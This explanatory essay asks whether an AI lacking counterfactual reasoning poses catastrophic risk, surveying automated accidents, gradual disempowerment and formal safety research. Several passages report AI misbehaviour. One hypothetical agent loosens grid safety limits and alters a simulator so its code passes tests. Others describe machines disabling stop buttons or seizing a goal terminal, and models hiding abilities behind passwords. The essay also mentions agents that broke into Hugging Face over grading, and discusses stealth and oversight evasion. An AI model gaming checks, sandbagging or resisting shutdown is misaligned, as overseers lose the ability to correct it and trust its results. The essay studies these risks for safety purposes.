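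These replies justify calling an AI without counterfactual reasoning a serious threat in the ordinary sense that nuclear weapons are one. It could make a catastrophe much more likely, and people could reduce the danger by controlling it. The replies do not show that such an AI would be a threat by itself, as an opponent with its own aims. A person who used it to kill millions would be a murderer using a powerful tool, so the replies do not refute the claim about loss of control. If "serious threat" includes misuse, the machine probably does not need counterfactual reasoning to pose one, though the evidence so far is that attackers have received substantial help, not that they have caused a catastrophe.

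## Could an AI without counterfactual reasoning cause a catastrophe that nobody intended?

An AI without counterfactual reasoning could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended if people connected it to something dangerous enough, or depended on it so heavily that they could not switch it off. No automated system has yet done harm on that scale. The known accidents show how simple programs can escape their operators' control, but in each case something stopped the damage long before it became catastrophic.

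### Harm without any reasoning

The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1918 killed tens of millions of people. A virus has no world model and predicts nothing. It copies itself inside living cells, and the versions that spread best become the most common.

Computer programs can spread in a similar way. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between machines across the early internet. He apparently meant no damage. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking the presence of a copy. This happened so often that copies piled up until the machines could do little but run them. The usual estimate is that the program affected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

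The virus, like the plants of the Late Devonian, shows that something can do enormous harm without reasoning, but both are weak evidence about AI. Influenza can grow in almost any human body, whereas an AI system needs suitable computers and electricity, and its owners can usually turn it off. Morris's program did spread without permission, but it came nowhere near killing anybody. Anyone arguing that AI could do much worse by accident has to explain how a mistake would grow faster than people could contain it.

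### Programs that react to one another

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length and analyse every trade in the market where the crash began.

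That market was for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unstable, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

Under this rule, the program's own selling can lead it to sell even more. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program tries to sell 900. If they then start passing the same contracts back and forth, volume might double to 20,000, and the program tries to sell 1,800, though nobody new wants to buy. The program had no model of how its own sales would affect the price.

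It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise. The sell-off had already spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m., and the main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

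Nothing had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest automated traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Those traders and the slower firms that also buy and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The market-data firm Nanex has disputed the seller's role, arguing that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study that found half of the seller's orders were to sell immediately at the market price.

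### A program faster than its operators

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software.

Knight had an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the order was complete. The firm stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the old function's activation signal. A technician installed it on seven servers but missed the eighth.

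When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received the signal and started the old function. Without the counter, the server kept sending orders. While filling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares in 45 minutes, effectively losing about $10 million a minute.

The program had no understanding of any kind. The people trying to stop it did, but they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function too. Before trading began, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them because staff did not normally read messages of that type. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss.

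### A false alarm of nuclear war

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass such warnings to his superiors. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

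Petrov judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual in the minutes that followed.

Some invented numbers show how much his main reason lowered the probability of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm like this one was 1 in 1,000. If every real attack would have produced the same signal, the probability of an attack given the alarm was about 9 percent. If only one real attack in a hundred would have started with so few missiles, that probability falls to about 0.1 percent.

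Petrov was working out what had probably caused the signal, which is not a counterfactual question. A computer could do the same calculation if someone had programmed it with what an American attack would look like. The warning system did not do this calculation, and it was safe that night only because it could not launch anything.

Nobody knows how close the world came to war. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a page from its museum at a former missile site, says that Petrov's decision is credited with preventing a mistaken retaliation. But Petrov could not have ordered one, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. Even so, of the documented accidents, this one had the fewest steps between the error and mass death, and the machine involved was far less intelligent than the people.

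### Slow harm

A catastrophe might also build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might lead to human extinction or to a decline from which humanity never recovers. Decisive risks come from one abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing power. Accumulative risks come from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

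She illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Faked recordings have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, since a public that can't agree on what is true will struggle to regulate anything.

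Most of these systems would need little understanding. A program can choose which video to show someone by learning what similar people watched, and it can learn to persuade by trying messages and keeping the ones that work. Some of the damage is deliberate, as with the attacks on power grids, but nobody intends the collapse. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and does not estimate how likely it is. She also leaves open how much disruption a society can take before it passes the point of no return, and the size of the risk largely depends on that threshold.

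*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of control that could happen even if every machine did its job well. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If machines did most of the work, that reason would be weaker, and strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force.

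Competition would drive companies and countries to hand decisions over to AI. Suppose a company finds that an AI makes purchasing decisions faster and more cheaply than its managers do. If it keeps the managers, rivals that use the AI can undercut it. A country whose neighbours have automated their armies would face similar pressure. Each decision might be sensible for whoever made it, but together they could leave people with no influence over their own future. The changes would also reinforce each other, because companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits lobbying against laws that protect workers.

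The machines in this account need not want power or plan to take it, but they must be good at a very wide range of work, which probably requires the ability to predict the effects of actions. Counterfactual reasoning would matter in some jobs, such as judging a case under the "but for" test. But employers choose systems for their cost and results, so they might give even those jobs to a machine that was bad at counterfactuals if its errors were hard to see.

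The argument is more convincing about people losing influence than about the loss being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation is not permanent disempowerment while people can still replace the machines and revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voters who depend on automated services for their income, food and news may find this hard to do. How hard would depend on what people had kept, such as paper records, trained staff and control of the electricity supply.

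### Capable systems with the wrong goal

Knight's program did harm because it was broken, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) covers machines that are extremely good at achieving a slightly wrong goal. In its example, an AI writes software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping power cuts rare and passing safety tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The grid has fewer small failures but is much more likely to have a huge one.

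In the mathematical version, a designer has true preferences about outcomes, r\*, which are too complicated to write down. The designer gives the agent an approximate goal, r̂. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the best expected result according to r̂.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the result with two others, both judged by the designer's true preferences:

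- *Contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A robot with such a policy would probably fall over and lie there.
- *Primordial value* is the best expected result of competently pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world to suit it.

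A catastrophe is any expected result below a chosen threshold, V, which lies between the two. The main theorem says that the agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ m).

The left side is the number of bits of information the goal contains about the designer's preferences. On the right, m is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D measures how far the threshold is above m. The remaining term, p, measures how achievable outcomes are. Each exact outcome has an average chance of being brought about by a capable agent across the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, the designer has to say which of a great many outcomes are acceptable, because most of those on any short list will be impossible.

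With V = 0.5 and m = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. If p is one in a trillion, it must contain at least 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far beyond what is practical, because describing one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes and a safe plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Those last estimates are guesses about the real world and do not follow from the theorem.

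The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People don't learn values that way, since anyone who understands why a blackout in Leeds is bad knows that one in Lyon would be bad too. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of equally good outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed would still be enormous. But their argument also assumes that an agent is about as likely to reach a whole group of similar outcomes as it is to reach a single one.

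"Capability" in this work means how well the agent optimises. As in the power-seeking theorem, the agent needs only interventional knowledge, which here means the probability of each outcome under each policy. The new theorem would also apply to an agent that had found the same policy by trial and error. So if the result holds for real systems, it holds for a system that can only predict the effects of actions.

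It is unclear whether the theorem does hold for them. The goal in the theorem never changes, whereas a designer who sees an AI tampering with a simulator can correct its goal. Companies also usually stop training a system before it has fully optimised its goal, and the version they release no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish when such systems are safe. They prove that an agent under weaker pressure to optimise can do better than the contemporary value, even with a goal that contains very little information. Their definition of catastrophe is relative to a threshold that the designer sets. If that threshold is the contemporary value, an agent that left things slightly worse than before would count as catastrophic, even if nobody was hurt.

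An AI can be dangerous because it is skilled enough to gain power over the world, or because people have already given it that power. Marklund and colleagues say that under their conditions simple or random behaviour is safe, and that the danger comes from competence. This seems to conflict with the history of automated accidents, in which very simple programs did the damage, but the risk also depends on what a program controls at the start. A robot that moves at random is harmless in an empty room, but not if it can reach a button that launches missiles.

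### Do people notice and repair the damage?

Accidents may stay small because people notice and correct them. The exchange's software paused trading for only five seconds, Knight disconnected its system, and Petrov reported a malfunction. Regulators later investigated both financial accidents. This is a good reason to expect most AI failures to be limited, even those of systems with no causal understanding, because the people around them can supply it.

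People's ability to correct faults is less reassuring when they repair only the fault they have just seen. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about goals. A designer can rule out any one bad outcome after discovering it, but there are too many possible bad outcomes to rule them all out in advance.

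Repairs can also come too late to prevent more deaths. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after software repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators sent pilots new instructions while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, before the fix was ready, the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

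When harm builds slowly, people may see nothing obvious to repair. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to the fragility of banks before a financial crisis. Banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves were too low for any bank to rescue the others. Since that crisis, central banks have run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for society's dependence on AI.

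She also explains why caution may fail even when people understand the danger. Each decision to use AI adds very little risk and often brings large benefits, so each looks justified, and no single decision-maker is responsible for the total risk. If each decision adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand decisions together create a chance of about 9.5 percent.

### The distance to catastrophic harm

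| Accident | Harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris's program, 1988 | About 6,000 computers disrupted | Administrators removed it |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Over 20,000 trades at absurd prices | A five-second automatic pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million lost | Staff stopped the orders after 45 minutes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 people killed | Regulators grounded the planes |
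| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | None | An officer disbelieved it |

The deadliest of these accidents killed fewer people than influenza kills in an ordinary week. To kill millions, an automated system would need a way to reach that many people, and the Soviet case shows that the most direct one is control of nuclear missiles. If a government let a warning system as simple as the one in 1983 launch missiles without human approval, a single false signal might be enough.

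Other routes require several safeguards to fail together, which is much more likely if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose an error becomes a disaster only if three safeguards fail, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. Now suppose all three run on the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance of a fault that disables them all. The chance of disaster rises to about 1.1 percent. In the same way, one fault could make hospitals, banks and power companies fail on the same day if they all bought the same AI system.

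People would also have to be unable to stop the system or to manage without it. Closing a stock exchange for five seconds does little harm, but switching off whatever runs a country's electricity and food distribution could itself kill people if nobody remembered how to do the work by hand. Even then, many countries would probably recover, because other countries may still be able to help when one country's institutions are destroyed. The harm would become permanent only if nearly every country depended on such systems in the same way.

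## Is an AI safer without counterfactual reasoning?

An AI without counterfactual reasoning would be a weaker opponent in a long struggle with people, but it would also be unable to recognise some of the harm it caused. Whether it would be safer on balance depends on its goals. Either way, a developer would need much more than a failed counterfactual test to show that a system was safe.

### Regret and responsibility

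Pearl has long thought that machines need counterfactuals to behave well. He uses "regret" to mean comparing what happened with what would have happened after a different choice. A delivery robot that arrives late can regret its route only if it can work out that another route would have been faster that day. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that robots without human intuitions about cause and effect could not say "I should have done better", so people would lose an important channel of communication with them. This would matter in practice because an engineer investigating an accident wants to know what the machine could have done differently.

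In the same interview, he described evil as putting one's own greed or grievance above the norms of society, and said a robot would be capable of it when it consistently ignored the parts of its software that maintain those norms. This is a reason to doubt that the ability would be enough, since a robot could know what it should have done and still do the same thing again.

By 2023 Pearl was openly doubtful. Mackenzie reminded him of their book's discussion of regret and asked whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgements. Pearl replied that regret and responsibility would "of course be part of AGI" and that engineers would build them with counterfactual logic, but added, "Where it will go, I don't know." In the same answer he warned that a machine might still decide to dominate the world, whatever sense of responsibility people gave it. He noted that Homo sapiens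 had wiped out the other kinds of human, and suggested that a machine might even try domination as an experiment, enjoy it and then pursue it.

The two statements are compatible. Counterfactual reasoning lets a machine judge its past conduct, but that judgement restrains the machine only if it cares about the people affected. A surgeon can use this reasoning to work out that a different stitch would have saved her patient, but a swindler can also use it to work out that a different story would have fooled his victim.

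### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes the most exact case that counterfactual reasoning is a protection. It compares two treatments for a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The survival rate is 80 percent with both treatments, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

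If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, 100 patients fare as follows:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Most doctors would prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues turn this preference into a definition. Suppose an agent took action a and the outcome was y. The harm is

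h = Σ<sub>y′</sub> P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y′ | A = a, Y = y) × max{0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)}.

Here ā is a default action used for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each outcome y′ that the default might have produced, the formula multiplies its probability by how much better off the person would have been. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so benefits in one possible case cannot cancel harm in another.

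Survival is worth 1 and death 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have had the allergy and would have had a 50 percent chance of recovering untreated, so the harm is 0.5. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would certainly have died anyway, so the harm is 0. The expected harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

A system that can predict only the effects of actions can work out that 80 percent of patients survive on either treatment and 50 percent survive without treatment, but it cannot calculate the harm from these figures. If the allergy affected only patients whom the disease was going to kill, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it affected only patients who would have recovered, treatment 2 would kill 20 of every 100 patients treated, all of whom would otherwise have lived. The survival rates would be the same in both cases. Richens and colleagues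 suggest that an agent without a full causal model could use the largest harm consistent with its data, but here that figure is 20 in 100 for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer treatment 1.

In practice, a hospital could record why patients died. The system would then predict that 20 in 100 patients on treatment 2 will die of an allergic reaction. If its designers penalised such deaths, it would choose treatment 1 without any counterfactual reasoning. Richens and colleagues prove that no fix of this kind works in every environment. They construct pairs of environments in which every action has the same distribution of outcomes, but the more harmful of two options in one environment is the less harmful in the other. A goal that depends only on actions and outcomes ranks the options the same way in both environments, so its ranking must be wrong in one of them, even if the system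 is retrained there.

The theorem shows that such environments exist, but it does not estimate how often a real system would encounter one. It also requires at least two options besides the default, and a person whose preferences depend partly on what happens to them.

Penalising risk is a poor substitute for penalising harm, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, but the return could vary widely. Her AI assistant can increase the investment up to twentyfold, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the $10 trade, however large the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. It treats losses caused by the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never cancels.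 It makes the $10 trade if it gives a dollar of harm about twelve times the weight of a dollar of return, but with a lighter penalty it increases the investment twentyfold.

The choice of default also matters a great deal. Richens and colleagues discuss a rival definition by Sander Beckers and others, which in simple cases compares the outcome with the best that any available action would have achieved. By that standard treatment 1 is harmful too, because 16 of the 20 patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Likewise, 16 of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived on treatment 1. So a machine can reason perfectly about counterfactuals and still rate the two treatments as equally harmful, if its designers chose this standard of comparison.

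Being able to reason counterfactually doesn't make an agent benevolent either. To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from its score, where h is the amount of harm and λ is the weight given to it. If λ is negative, the same calculation produces an agent that gives up benefits to do more harm. They also say that an agent designed to avoid harm could still cause it by relying on a wrong model or by exploring unsafely.

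### Planning in an altered world

Some safety proposals with "counterfactual" in their names require less of the machine. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a machine that learns to predict the real world and then plans in a deliberately inaccurate version of it. The machine finds the action that would work best in the inaccurate version and performs it in the real world.

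Holtman uses this to design an emergency stop button. In the altered world, pressing the button does nothing. In the earlier off-switch example, leaving the switch alone was worth 6 to the system, because an operator might stop it before it finished a task worth 10, and disabling the switch was worth 9. In the altered world nobody can interrupt the task, so leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9. The system therefore leaves the switch alone, and the switch still works in the real world. Holtman adds two automatic stops, one after a set time and one if the system expects to achieve its goal so well that it may be gaining power too fast.

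The same method can protect people's ability to correct the machine's goal. Suppose a machine earns points for making paperclips, and people can type a new goal into a terminal. The machine could make ten paperclips, or type in a goal that awards it 10<sup>10000</sup> points whatever happens. An ordinary planner would type in the new goal, and fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1 percent chance of winning. In the altered world, the machine scores all future events by the goal it has now, so it gains nothing by tampering with the terminal.

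Holtman acknowledges that the design could still fail. A machine built to make paperclips might block access to the stop button so that it could threaten people into helping. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, or build a second machine with no stop button. The design also assumes that engineers can edit the world in which the machine plans, which is difficult with today's language models because their predictions and goals are not in separate parts.

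Holtman says that his mathematics is the same as Pearl's at a deeper level, but that he uses causal models as specifications for building an agent, while Pearl mainly uses them as theories about the real world. Answering a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense also requires reasoning back from something that happened to its hidden causes, whereas Holtman's machine reasons only forward. His online introduction, *Graphical world models counterfactuals and machine learning*, illustrates an altered world with a game in which a player adds up two dice. Replacing one die with one that has a six on every face raises the average score from 7 to 9.5. Calculating the new average doesn't require knowing how any past throw turned out.

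A system that can only predict the effects of its actions could therefore use Holtman's safety mechanisms. Its designers would have to decide how to alter the world, and the system would only have to predict what its actions would do in that altered world.

Holtman also considers making an agent safer by having it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. He calls the safety benefits of such short-sightedness "somewhat underwhelming". Even so, this limit is a more direct protection than a lack of counterfactual reasoning, because the agent never starts a scheme whose benefits would come after those steps.

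### Learning the wrong cause

Poor causal understanding can also cause accidents. Researchers call one common form causal confusion, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A program learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well. On the road, the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program drives towards a pedestrian without slowing down. A program trained with the dashboard hidden learns to watch the road instead.

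The driving story is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by showing a program its own previous action. They also cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator, where one program could see the car's recent path and another could not. The program with more information was better at predicting what the human driver would do, but it drove worse:

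| | Saw recent path | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Average interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Average collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied widely between runs, so the second comparison is less certain than it looks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. For example, a car stopped at a junction might stay there because stopped cars in the recordings usually remained stopped for the next fraction of a second.

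The remedies for causal confusion involve changing something and watching the result. De Haan and colleagues point out that if someone switched the brake light on and off by hand, the human driver's behaviour would not change, showing that the light was not the cause. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes varying the state in which the task begins, and tests this on two simple simulated machines. Both methods supply interventional knowledge. Causal confusion is therefore mainly a danger with systems limited to associations, and a system could overcome it without learning to answer counterfactual questions.

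The confused driving programs were bad at driving, but a system can also pursue the wrong goal competently. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and went to the end. It had learned how to act in the game, but it had picked up a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

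Counterfactual reasoning would not have been enough to correct this mistake, because the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted every training level equally well. The agent needed levels where the coin was not at the end. Without them, more skill would only have made it better at reaching the end.

Larger training sets have not removed the problem. In 2025 Youguang Xing and colleagues reported that general-purpose robot controllers trained on large datasets still relied on features irrelevant to the task. This can happen when each part of a dataset has its own camera angle and its own tasks, so that the angle predicts what the robot should do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also acted on a causal mistake, in their case about how OpenAI would grade their work.

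### The missing ability as evidence of safety

Could a developer tell a regulator that its system is safe because it cannot answer counterfactual questions? The developer would have to establish four things:

1. The system could not do the harm in question without the ability.
2. Tests can reliably detect the ability.
3. Further training or better prompting will not soon bring it out.
4. Tools and people will not supply it.

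The argument that an AI is safer because it lacks counterfactual reasoning fails in most uses, because misuse and accidents can happen without that ability. It is plausible only for a system trying to win a long, open conflict with people who adapt to it. Even if the argument held for such a system, the developer would need separate evidence about every other kind of harm.

A low test score is hard to interpret. The model may have the ability but answer too cautiously, do badly when limited to one word, or fail on purpose. Tests also can't easily rule out rare successes. If a model fails all 200 questions, its true success rate is probably below about 1.5 percent, but a system with a 1 percent success rate would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. This matters more when a task allows repeated attempts. Someone guessing at a chemical recipe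 may be able to try many times, while a system trying to escape its operators might get caught at the first failure.

An ability may also appear soon after the test. For example, a more detailed prompt greatly improved GPT-4o's answers to CounterBench questions. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often restored them. A developer that keeps control of its model can retest it after each change. If the developer publishes the model for download, others can train it further, and the original test result may soon be out of date.

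The last requirement covers the model's tools and users as well as the model itself. A language model that cannot calculate a counterfactual may be able to write a program that does, or may work for a person who can. The developer would therefore have to test the model with the tools it will have when deployed, and restrict who can use it and for what.

The safety argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, and good evidence for one claim might support another, but an argument that depends on four doubtful claims is still much weaker than any one of them.

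It can be reasonable to argue that an AI is safe because it lacks some ability, if the harm depends closely on that ability. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed tests of stealth, meaning the ability to get around human oversight, and of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by secretly working against its developers. A secret plot much more obviously requires stealth than the ability to answer questions about alternative pasts. Their argument depends on good testing, and it does not cover misuse or accidents.

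### What developers test for

The leading AI companies publish frameworks in which they identify the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. They revise these frameworks often, and the versions listed here have different dates.

| Framework | Main abilities or risks covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Help with chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
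| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Help with biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; undermining human control |

None of the three sets a separate threshold for causal or counterfactual reasoning. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest because it includes "instrumental reasoning", where the concern is that a model might understand its situation well enough, and be stealthy enough, to undermine human control. A model could reach that level by predicting how people will respond to its actions, so this does not test counterfactual reasoning either.

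It is sensible to leave counterfactual reasoning out of the criteria for deciding when an AI system needs safeguards. A test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network measures the danger directly, regardless of whether the model succeeds through counterfactual reasoning, forecasting or memory.

Tests of dangerous tasks cover only the tasks somebody thought to include, so tests of causal reasoning could help by giving early warning. If a new model was suddenly much better at working out why its attempts had failed, its developer would have good reason to repeat the tests for sabotage and weapons, and to give the model more attempts at each task.
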